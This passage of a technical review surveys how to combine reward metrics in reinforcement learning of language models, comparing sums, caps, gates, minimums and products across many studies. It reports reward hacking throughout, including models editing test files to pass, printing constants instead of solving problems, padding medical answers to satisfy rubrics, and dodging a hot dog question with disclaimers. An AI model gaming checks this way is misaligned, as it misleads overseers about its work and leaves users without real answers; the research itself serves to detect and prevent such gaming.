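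The log-sigmoid prevented the worst damage but left the model no better than its starting point on AlpacaEval, and the reward again rose while the win rate fell. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' single-property results. The two groups used different models and data, and Fu and colleagues ran their comparison at a KL coefficient of only 0.005, whereas Wang and colleagues tried a range. The log-sigmoid's lack of a floor may also matter, because very negative rewards, like very positive ones, can disturb the critic.

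Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw rewards on four models trained for helpfulness, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate collapsed to zero with raw rewards but remained stable with PAR. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with raw rewards but kept a win rate above 60 per cent with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic for PAR to stabilise and can magnify the small differences between rewards that saturation leaves. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with raw rewards and ended near 62 per cent with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with raw rewards (84 per cent) than with PAR (81 per cent). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, reached about 74 per cent on Llama3.1-8B.

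PAR also did little to improve the best version of a model saved during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's comparisons by hand. They put the PAR-trained model's win rate at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5, although each agreed with GPT-5-nano on only about three-quarters of the comparisons. All 200 involved responses from the PAR-trained model, so the check supports PAR's own win rate more than its lead over other methods.

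### What a floor does when there are two metrics

Fu and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, so their results don't show how PAR would trade one metric against another. Adding two PAR rewards would bring back some of the weakness of a plain sum. A response with a probability of 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness would score 1.0, while one with 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.02 for harmlessness would score 1.01, so the model could give up nearly all harmlessness and still gain. Adding log-sigmoid rewards instead ranks responses by the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.25 for the balanced response and 0.02 for the other, so the balanced response scores much higher. Because the log-sigmoid has no floor, it keeps penalizing a collapse in one metric, but it also allows the extreme negative rewards that may disrupt training.

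Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a function that increases this punishment. They left the helpfulness score unchanged and replaced the harmlessness score h with

ln(1 + h) if h is above 0, and 2h otherwise

Each point of harmlessness counts double below the threshold and adds less and less above it. The researchers trained Gemma 2B on the sum of the two terms and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum of the raw scores. The plain sum produced some obvious gaming. For example, when a user asked for hot dog toppings, that model didn't name any, but wished the user a great day and said it wasn't a doctor.

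The researchers also tested each half of the function separately. The table shows how often a larger Gemma model judged each version better than the plain-sum model, leaving out ties.

| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steeper below the threshold and flatter above it | 75 | 52 |
| Flatter above only | 88 | 7 |
| Steeper below only | 65 | 60 |

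Flattening the score above the threshold made the model avoid answering questions, and 82 per cent of its harmlessness comparisons were ties. This is odd, because flattening never increases the return to harmlessness, so it should have left the model more willing to help. Marginal returns alone therefore don't seem to predict where training will end up, though Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the chosen parameters. The steeper penalty, used alone, beat the plain sum on both properties, so the gain in this experiment came more from penalising low scores than from limiting the reward for high ones. Because the researchers didn't compare their function with sums that used other weights, a heavier weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same improvement.

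Two smaller tests added a floor to a single reward. *LongR* (2026) describes a reward for reasoning about long texts that had a ceiling of 1 but no floor. Adding a floor of −1 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a long-text benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small Llama model solved 58 per cent of a set of school maths problems when its learned reward had no limits, and between 52 and 58 per cent with various floors and ceilings. That experiment also used a KL penalty and kept updating the reward model during training. A reward model that changes along with the policy is harder to exploit for long, so there may have been little exploitation for the limits to prevent.

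### Setting the limits from the current responses

A fixed curve can level off in the wrong place when the scale of the scores varies. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this in training with rubrics, where a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. The score for each criterion is the log of the judge's probability of answering yes minus the log of its probability of answering no. When the judge was Mistral-7B, the scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria differed by about 22 points on average. A sigmoid turns most scores on that scale into almost exactly 0 or 1. In one group of responses, this happened to 23 of the 24 scores, which removed nearly all the information about the judge's confidence.

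Putting every criterion on the same scale didn't solve the problem. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that satisfying any criterion added the same amount on average. The share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order by total score fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. If a judge's scores on a criterion barely distinguish good responses from bad ones, stretching those scores also magnifies their errors.

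The proposed alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, splits all the scores for the current group of responses into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. For the scores −12, −10, −9, 8, 9 and 30, the medians are −10 and 9, so the score of 30 counts as 9 and the score of −12 counts as −10. Two responses' scores on any single criterion can then differ by at most 19 points before averaging.

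Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks that had 31 or 32 criteria each. The table shows WritingBench scores averaged over three training runs. A critic model assigns these scores on a scale from 10 to 100.

| Reward for each criterion | WritingBench score |
|---|---:|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 |
| Raw score | 45.8 |
| Fixed sigmoid | 48.5 |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 52.2 |

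Both bounded rewards beat the raw sum by much more than the variation between runs (standard deviations below 0.5). The fixed sigmoid helped in training even though it had ranked responses slightly less accurately than the raw scores in three of four earlier tests.

These limits change with the responses, as did those of the unsuccessful clipping method in Fu and colleagues' comparison. If a model learned to inflate all its scores together, the upper median would rise too. Fan and colleagues measured writing quality and ranking accuracy, so their results don't show whether the method would resist that kind of gaming. They also rank responses by the number of criteria satisfied, so success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. That suits a long checklist better than a pair of metrics where failure on either makes the response unacceptable.

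## Does requiring both metrics at once protect the primary task?

A rule that requires both metrics at once, such as the minimum of two pass-or-fail rewards, gives no reward for success on only one. In the effort example, where the agent could game P, the minimum eliminated the gaming. Li and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the primary metric is correctness and the model can game the easy, secondary reward. They trained the same language models under several rules, and the minimum usually protected correctness no better than the sum.

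Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on hard maths problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. P is 1 if the final answer is correct, and S is either a brevity reward or a negative-answer reward. The brevity reward is 1 if the response has fewer than 200 tokens. Some short solutions are correct, so a response can earn both P and the brevity reward. The negative-answer reward is 1 if the final answer is below zero, which imitates a faulty grader. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward nearly always conflicts with correctness.

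### Why training drifts towards the easier metric

Li and colleagues explain why sums fail with a model in which a policy chooses among three actions. One action earns nothing. The easy action always earns S, and also earns P with probability η. The task action earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns P alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. So η measures how compatible the two metrics are, and ρ measures how often an honest attempt succeeds.

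Suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Under an equal-weight sum, the easy action averages 0.55 and the task action 0.505. In general, the easy action leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (score for one success − score for none)

This is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Even a model that is very good at the task sometimes fails, while the easy action always earns S.

The theorem covers every rule that treats the two metrics alike, never lowers the score when a metric rises, and gives a higher score for one success than for none. Under any such rule, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action to 1, whatever the starting point. The proof uses the average update at each step and ignores sampling noise. The drift can be slow, and the policy can move towards the task action first. In one calculation, the policy started with the task action at 45 per cent and the easy action at 5 per cent. GRPO at first raised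 the probability of the task action, then drove it towards zero over about 10,000 updates.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on how much S is really worth. If the true value is 0.9P + 0.1S, the easy action is worth 0.19 and the task action is worth 0.83. If brevity mattered almost as much as correctness, the easy action could be the better choice.

The minimum falls outside the theorem because it gives no reward for a single success. In this model, both actions then earn 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, so the task action still has no advantage. Li and colleagues' proof for actions with identical rewards therefore applies, and it shows that whichever action is more common at the start takes over. If η = 0, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing.

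### Results on maths problems

The next table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
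| 0.9P + 0.1S | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Correctness-only training is a fairer baseline than the untrained models. Their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut off many of them before they reached an answer.

Under the equal-weight sum with the brevity reward, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, just a template with a number in it. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model showed no working and answered 1, but the correct answer is 4. With the negative-answer reward, nearly every answer was negative. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent either collapse, and a penalty a hundred times stronger left the models about as inaccurate as they were before training.

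### How the minimum came to reward guesses

Training on the minimum with the brevity reward produced the same nine-token template. A bare guess is sometimes right and then earns the full reward. After training, 12.5 per cent of the smaller model's responses and 20.5 per cent of the larger model's were both short and correct, up from 0.6 and 0.3 per cent before training. Guessing was therefore far more likely to earn the reward than the long solutions the models normally wrote. In the three-action model, by contrast, both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards.

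Under this rule, a correct 300-token solution got no reward, the same as a wrong one. *PAPO* (2026), a study of rewards for reasoning, notes that a pass-or-fail reward gives a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess the same advantage. Under the minimum, the lucky guess scores higher if the derivation is too long.

Guessing didn't earn the highest possible score. Models trained with the gate gave short, correct responses 16.4 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 33.2 per cent at the larger, so they would have scored higher on the minimum than the models trained on it. As in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiments, the minimum-trained models got stuck before reaching the highest score. Once nearly every sampled response is a bare guess, the group rarely contains a worked solution for GRPO to reinforce.

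With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gives a reward only on the 5 per cent of problems whose correct answer is negative. The smaller model learned something from these and reached 0.387, well below the 0.481 it reached when rewarded for correctness alone. The larger model gave negative answers 76 per cent of the time. It lost no reward by giving negative answers to the other problems, because correct positive answers received none.

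The minimum did better in one further test. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on an easier set of problems, with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. Under the minimum, both models kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 by reasoning within the limit, compared with 0.766 after correctness-only training. Their accuracy before training was about 0.5 and 0.55, so correct reasoning may have been common enough to compete with guessing. The minimum still failed with the negative-answer reward. Pass@4 fell to 0.083 for the smaller Llama model and 0.235 for the larger, compared with more than 0.92 for both after correctness-only training.

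### Why a small weight can have a large effect

Under 0.9P + 0.1S, a correct answer gets at least nine times the reward of a wrong answer that meets the secondary criterion. Yet this sum failed in three of the four maths experiments, partly because of GRPO's standardisation.

Suppose none of the eight responses in a group is correct and one is negative. The negative response earns a reward of 0.1 and the others earn 0. After standardisation, the negative response has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the negative response had earned 1 or 0.001. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the general rule that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the share of responses with each value.

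As long as the weight is above zero, its size therefore affects training only in groups that also contain a correct answer. If each response has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain none.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on S can be relative to the weight on P before their three-action model switches to the easy action. The table is for the case where no response can earn both rewards. The last two columns differ in which action is more common at the start.

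| Success rate ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, task action more common | GRPO, easy action more common |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Standardisation makes the sum safer on problems the model usually solves and more dangerous on problems it usually fails. At ρ = 0.2, even a weight ratio of 1 to 1,000 led to the easy action from both starting points. A training set normally contains some hard problems, so no single positive weight is safe for the whole set.

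The training runs fit this account. With the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and smaller weights only delayed the collapse. The larger model, which solves more problems, did almost as well with a weight of 0.1 as with correctness alone.

Without the division, advantages again reflect the size of the reward gaps. In Liu and colleagues' example of a two-response group, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while rewards of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. The equal-weight sum still collapsed on both Qwen models even without the division. Li and colleagues did not report a run that combined a small weight with undivided advantages, but their model suggests a 0.9/0.1 sum without the division would be safe wherever honest attempts succeed more than one time in nine.

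*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same cancellation in language-model agents that earned an extra reward for predicting their next observation. Varying the weight on this reward tenfold left the standardised signal about the same size, and training collapsed in every run.

The same effect can undo a saturating reward. Under 40P/(P + 10), responses with P = 1,000 and P = 1,001 score about 39.6040 and 39.6044. In a group of just these two, GRPO gives them the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Saturation still helps when the group is more varied. If three responses have P = 10, 100 and 1,000 and the reward is P itself, their advantages are about −0.81, −0.60 and 1.41, so training pushes the model away from the middle response. With the saturating reward they are −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89, so the most inflated response has a much smaller lead over the middle one. But as training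 moves all the responses towards the flat part of the curve, standardisation stretches the remaining gaps. A cap avoids this because all responses above it get the same reward, and a group with equal rewards produces no update.

Small gaps between reward-model scores are also mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved training with noisy reward-model scores but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the problem in image generation, where similar images receive nearly identical scores. Dividing by the small spread of these scores turns minor reward-model errors into large advantages, which the generator learns to exploit.

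Standardisation also cancels the effect of the log-sigmoid rule from the previous section when both metrics are pass or fail. Each log-sigmoid term then has only two values, so every success adds the same amount to the total. GRPO converts these totals into the same advantages as the plain sum. Li and colleagues ran this version as a check, and it collapsed in the same way.

### Paying for the secondary metric only after success

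Li and colleagues propose the gate P(1 + γS)/(1 + γ), which gives every wrong answer 0, whether or not it earns S. A correct answer gets 1 if it also earns S and 1/(1 + γ) if it doesn't. Since a wrong answer always has the lowest possible score, its advantage is never positive, however GRPO rescales the rewards.

In the three-action model, the task action now leads by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + γ). This lead is positive for every γ as long as the model sometimes solves the problem and the two metrics are not perfectly compatible. The second theorem shows that GRPO then converges to the task action from any starting point.

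The guarantee depends on the easy action being no more likely than the task action to earn both rewards. Short answers can violate this condition. With γ = 1, a short correct answer earns twice as much as a long correct one, so writing briefly has the higher expected reward whenever its accuracy is more than half that of writing at length. For other values of γ, the threshold is 1/(1 + γ). Optimizing the gated reward can therefore reduce correctness, and a larger γ allows a larger reduction.

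On maths, the gate with γ = 1 did reduce the accuracy of individual answers, from 31.0 to 28.2 per cent on the smaller model and from 50.3 to 43.8 per cent on the larger. It also shortened responses by 33 and 44 per cent respectively. On the smaller model, 38.6 per cent of responses were short and wrong, though these earned nothing. Li and colleagues also tried values of γ from 0.25 to 4 on that model. Accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent and never fell to the level of bare guesses. With the negative-answer reward, which leaves almost nothing to gain from S, the gate matched correctness-only training.

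On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, correctness-only training reached an accuracy of 0.708. With brevity added, accuracy was 0.663 under the gate and 0.579 under the equal-weight sum. With the negative-answer reward, the gate reached 0.711. The sum's accuracy roughly matched that of correctness-only training for most of that run and then fell to 0.044, so a shorter run would not have shown the failure.

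Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems. P is 1 if a program passes all its tests. One version of S rewards programs that finish within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do. The other sets the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The table gives pass@4 on 185 test problems.

| Training reward | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
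|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Under the sum, the models learned to write programs that exit immediately, for example by printing a constant without reading the input. Under the gate with the 60-millisecond reward, the programs' average running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the smaller model and from 486 to 434 for the larger, with no loss of correctness. In one case, the gate-trained model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. The programming experiments did not test the minimum. With only 185 problems, the small differences between the gate and correctness-only training mean little.

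All the secondary rewards in these experiments are artificial, and correctness is a reliable primary metric, so the results don't show how the gate performs when the model can fake P.

### Choosing which metric controls the gate

A designer who knows that correctness is the goal can make it P. For less obvious cases, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each metric alone for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy moves from the starting model. The metric that moves the model least becomes the primary one, because they expect a metric with an easy exploit to pull the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering every question with a bare number.

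They measure the movement with KL divergence per token, calculated on text written by the trained copy. The choice of text matters because the starting model almost never produces the new behaviour. Suppose a trained copy uses a trick in 5 per cent of its responses and otherwise behaves as before. On text from the starting model, the divergence is at most about 0.05, however rarely that model used the trick. On text from the trained copy, it is about 0.49 if the starting model used the trick once in a million responses, and about 1.18 if it did so once in a trillion.

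The test selected correctness in all eight combinations of model and secondary reward. The secondary reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. If the divergence had been calculated on the starting model's text, the test would have selected brevity over correctness on Qwen3-4B.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that little movement doesn't prove a metric reflects the true goal. The test favours whichever metric rewards behaviour already typical of the starting model, so it could give the wrong result if the exploit was common from the start or if every metric had a rare exploit. It also requires an extra training run for each metric, and the gate needs one metric that clearly deserves priority. When brevity and negative answers were both rewarded as secondary metrics, the gate kept 82 per cent of the accuracy achieved by correctness-only training on the smaller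 model and 90 per cent on the larger.

### Requiring rubric criteria to hold together

A rubric may contain dozens of criteria, and under the usual weighted sum a model can make up for failing hard ones by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice, where a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the score as the right decision about emergency care. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same questions and criteria, varying how they combined the judge's verdicts.

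In one version, a language model sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups without changing their wording, and a group counted only if the response met all its criteria. Each group's weight was the sum of its criteria's weights, and the reward was the weighted average over groups. Suppose a group has three criteria that a response meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Increasing the hard criterion's probability raises the group's chance of success by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times that increase, while the factor for an easy criterion is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With equal weights, the same increase in any of the three probabilities would raise the expected weighted sum equally.

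The study measured coverage and appropriateness, each with a maximum score of 100. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
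|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Everything rewritten as a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost.

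The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. It recovered 10.8 points. But partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall mark, so the researchers don't claim that a strict requirement is the better operator. With all three rewards, the judge no longer scores and rewards each criterion separately. When all the criteria were put into a single group under GRPO, about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

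In tests on the untrained model's answers, grouping removed the reward for empty mentions but didn't increase the penalty for leaving out the main advice. Adding the name of a checklist item without any analysis raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100 but left the grouped reward almost unchanged (−0.3). Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under grouping, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

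Two other changes to the training helped less than grouping. Responses 42 per cent shorter scored 27.1 for appropriateness, and giving critical criteria three times the weight left the score at 25.3. A strong KL penalty raised it to 49.3, mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the weighted sum's score to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. That criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so the result shows how much measuring the missing quality directly can help.

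Every version in the table still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward is still a sum across groups in all versions except the single-group version and the overall mark, so extra material can still raise it. ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 under the weighted sum.

The benefit also varied by subject. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, the weighted sum lowered a similar measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, there was no loss to recover, because the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

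All these scores come from a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, compared medical answers without seeing any rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. They disagreed about ProRubric, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model's answers in 33 per cent of the decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 80 per cent.

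## When does multiplying the two metrics work?

When the primary metric P is multiplied by the secondary metric S, the marginal return to P equals S, so an agent gains little by faking P if doing so also drives S close to zero. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the primary metric was reliable and the secondary one was easy to exploit. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the model can fake the primary metric and the secondary metric may expose the fake.

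Their method trains two models side by side. The generator writes answers. The discriminator reads an answer and estimates the probability, D, that it came from a set of demonstrations and not from the generator. The demonstrations are usually human work, so D is roughly the probability that a person wrote the answer. A verifier, such as a set of software tests, passes or fails each answer, and the reward is

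reward = V × D

where V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes. If a certain kind of answer makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and a share π of the generator's answers, an ideal discriminator gives it

D = ρ/(ρ + π)

A trick that appears in 1 per cent of the demonstrations and in half of the generator's answers would get a D of about 0.02. The reward for using the trick falls as the generator uses it more often.

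### Why the multiplier should be positive and bounded

The average reward is the pass rate times the average multiplier among the answers that pass. Damani and colleagues therefore require that the average multiplier not be negative, because passing more often would then lower the reward. They also require that no single multiplier be enormous, because a few enormous multipliers can outweigh the pass rate, and they make training erratic. The table gives four possible multipliers at three values of D.

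| Multiplier | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9999 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ln(D/(1 − D)) | −1.39 | 0 | 9.21 |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 9.21 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

With the first multiplier, a correct answer that looks machine-made earns −1.39 and a wrong answer earns 0, so training would favour wrong answers. The square root is never negative, but a model that passes 1 per cent of the time with D = 0.9999 would average the same reward as one that always passes with D = 0.5. With D itself as the multiplier, the first model averages 0.01 and the second 0.5. Of the four, only D meets both requirements, and Damani and colleagues use it in all their experiments.

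A multiplier can also be too small to be useful. If the discriminator recognised every generated answer, D would be close to zero for all of them and the generator would have almost nothing to learn from. Damani and colleagues therefore update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers drops below 80 per cent.

### A test that the model can rewrite

In Countdown-Code, the model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. It receives an empty solution file and a file of tests, and must return the completed solution with the tests unchanged. The training reward depends on whether the solution passes the test file the model returns, so the model can earn it by editing the tests. To measure true accuracy, the researchers run the same solution against the original tests.

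Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 10 per cent of which tampered with the tests. When they trained it further on the verifier alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead. A KL penalty didn't help, as the model gamed more than 96 per cent of the problems at all three strengths they tried, including zero. They suggest that a tampered answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one, so a penalty on individual tokens barely distinguishes them.

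Multiplying by D raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, close to the result of training on the original tests. The gaming rate was about 1 per cent. Gaming rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Training on D alone also produced little gaming but barely improved accuracy. The model needed the verifier in order to learn arithmetic, and it needed the discriminator to keep it from editing the tests.

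The gaming rate is lower than the formula for D predicts. When all of the generator's passing answers are tampered, an ideal discriminator gives them a D of about 0.09 and would give an honest answer nearly 1. But when only 1 per cent are tampered, tampering is rarer than in the demonstrations, so tampered answers get a D of 0.91, against 0.48 for honest ones. An ideal discriminator would therefore push gaming back up to at least the 10 per cent found in the demonstrations. The actual discriminator took half of its generated examples from a random sample of all earlier passing answers, so it may have kept training on tampered answers from around step 30 long after the generator had stopped producing them. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method always prevents gaming. It also needs demonstrations that contain mostly good behaviour.

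### Adding and multiplying on the same task

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the sum of the verifier and discriminator scores, V + D. On Countdown-Code, these models did clearly worse than those trained on the product, V × D, because a tampered answer still received the verifier's point when the discriminator detected the tampering.

To see when that point is decisive, suppose the discriminator scores honest answers 0.5, whether or not they pass, and tampered answers 0.02. The table gives the average reward for each approach.

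| Approach | V + D | V × D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edit the tests | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Solve honestly, 20% success | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Solve honestly, 60% success | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The sum favours editing the tests at the model's starting accuracy. It would favour honest work at the accuracy the model could have reached, but a model that has stopped doing arithmetic never reaches that accuracy. The product favours honest work from the start.

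In general, if honest attempts succeed with probability p, the sum favours them when their D exceeds that of tampering by more than 1 − p. The product favours them when their D is more than 1/p times that of tampering. At p = 0.2, the sum needs a gap of more than 0.8, while the product needs a ratio of more than five, which a discriminator that spots tampering easily can produce. But with these values of D, the product also favours tampering once honest attempts succeed less than 4 per cent of the time.

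The only sum Damani and colleagues tested was unweighted. In the example, honest work would be the better choice at 20 per cent success if the sum gave D more than about 1.67 times the weight of V. Their result shows that multiplication worked without a weight to choose, but not that it beats a well-chosen weighted sum.

Their version of GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which probably matters here. With the division, a tampered answer that earned 0.02 in a group of failed attempts would get the same advantage as a correct, honest answer in its place, so the discriminator's low mark would have no effect in that group. Small weights lost their effect in the same way in Li and colleagues' experiments.

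In bug fixing, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference. Damani and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct faulty Python programs from programming contests, with the human fixes as demonstrations. After training on the tests alone, the model rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as high as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits close to human ones in size.

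No easy trick passed the tests in this task, so the model could not gain an unearned point under the sum. Under either rule, a correct small edit scores higher than a correct rewrite or a small edit that fails. The discriminator's score also changes gradually, because a slightly smaller edit looks slightly more human, so the model can improve in small steps. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the test file is either intact or altered.

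The multiplier has to measure the intended quality. Multiplying by the score of a discriminator that judged only length, for example, would enforce only human-like length. In a third task, writing stories, the discriminator at first read the full text and relied heavily on length, which made the length of the model's stories swing widely during training. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the verifier's reward.

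### A search agent that stopped getting answers right

Multiplication can also work in the other direction, with correctness as the multiplier and the easier rewards as the thing it controls. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a language model with 4 billion parameters that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The original reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

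reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The other three parts penalise extra searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Like grounding, each has its own weight.

On questions outside the training set, the agent's answers matched the correct ones exactly about 26.8 per cent of the time at step 500. By step 1,000 that had fallen to 19.9 per cent, although the training reward had climbed to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88 per cent. The agent was making about one search per question. A single search followed by an answer copied from the wrong sentence would satisfy every part of this reward except F1.

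Verma places the collapse near step 1,302, where the reward was still rising while accuracy fell and responses grew until they hit the length limit. By his own figures, though, accuracy had already been falling for some time. When he doubled the length limit, the collapse returned at step 1,416, so he concluded that the reward's structure was at fault. He thought changing the weights would only have moved the exploit elsewhere.

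The revised reward multiplies the behavioural parts by a function of F1. If B is their total (grounding minus the three penalties), the formula is

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor F1 · σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. With B = 0.5, a completely wrong answer earned 0.5 under the old reward and earns 0 under the new one, while a correct answer earns 1.5 under the old and 1.37 under the new.

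Like Li and colleagues' gate, this formula gives a wrong answer no credit for the easier metrics. Because F1 gives partial credit, the factor rises gradually, and an answer that is nearly right still earns something for good searching. The formula also removes the penalties for a wrong answer, so an agent that expects to fail loses nothing by searching fifty times. The penalties must also stay small, because at B = −1.5 a correct answer would earn about −0.10, less than a wrong one, which is the negative multiplier problem again.

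Verma writes that the gate stopped the hacking, but his measurements support a weaker claim. In a later comparison, the agent without the gate declined and did worse than the gated agent, but it didn't collapse. The behavioural rewards were still worth keeping, because an agent trained on F1 alone collapsed after making many useless searches. The best version of the agent also used Clip-Cov, a separate technique for keeping a model's outputs varied during training. Two evaluations of that version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma did not resolve this 7.7-point discrepancy, which is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 that first revealed the problem.

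Verma's comparison with published systems doesn't settle the matter. The agent averaged 28.2 per cent over six sets of questions, against 33.9 for Search-R1, an earlier agent with 3 billion parameters, though it was ahead on two of them. Its scores on TriviaQA and NQ, which are among the six, match those he reports elsewhere for a run in which he changed only the description of the search tool.

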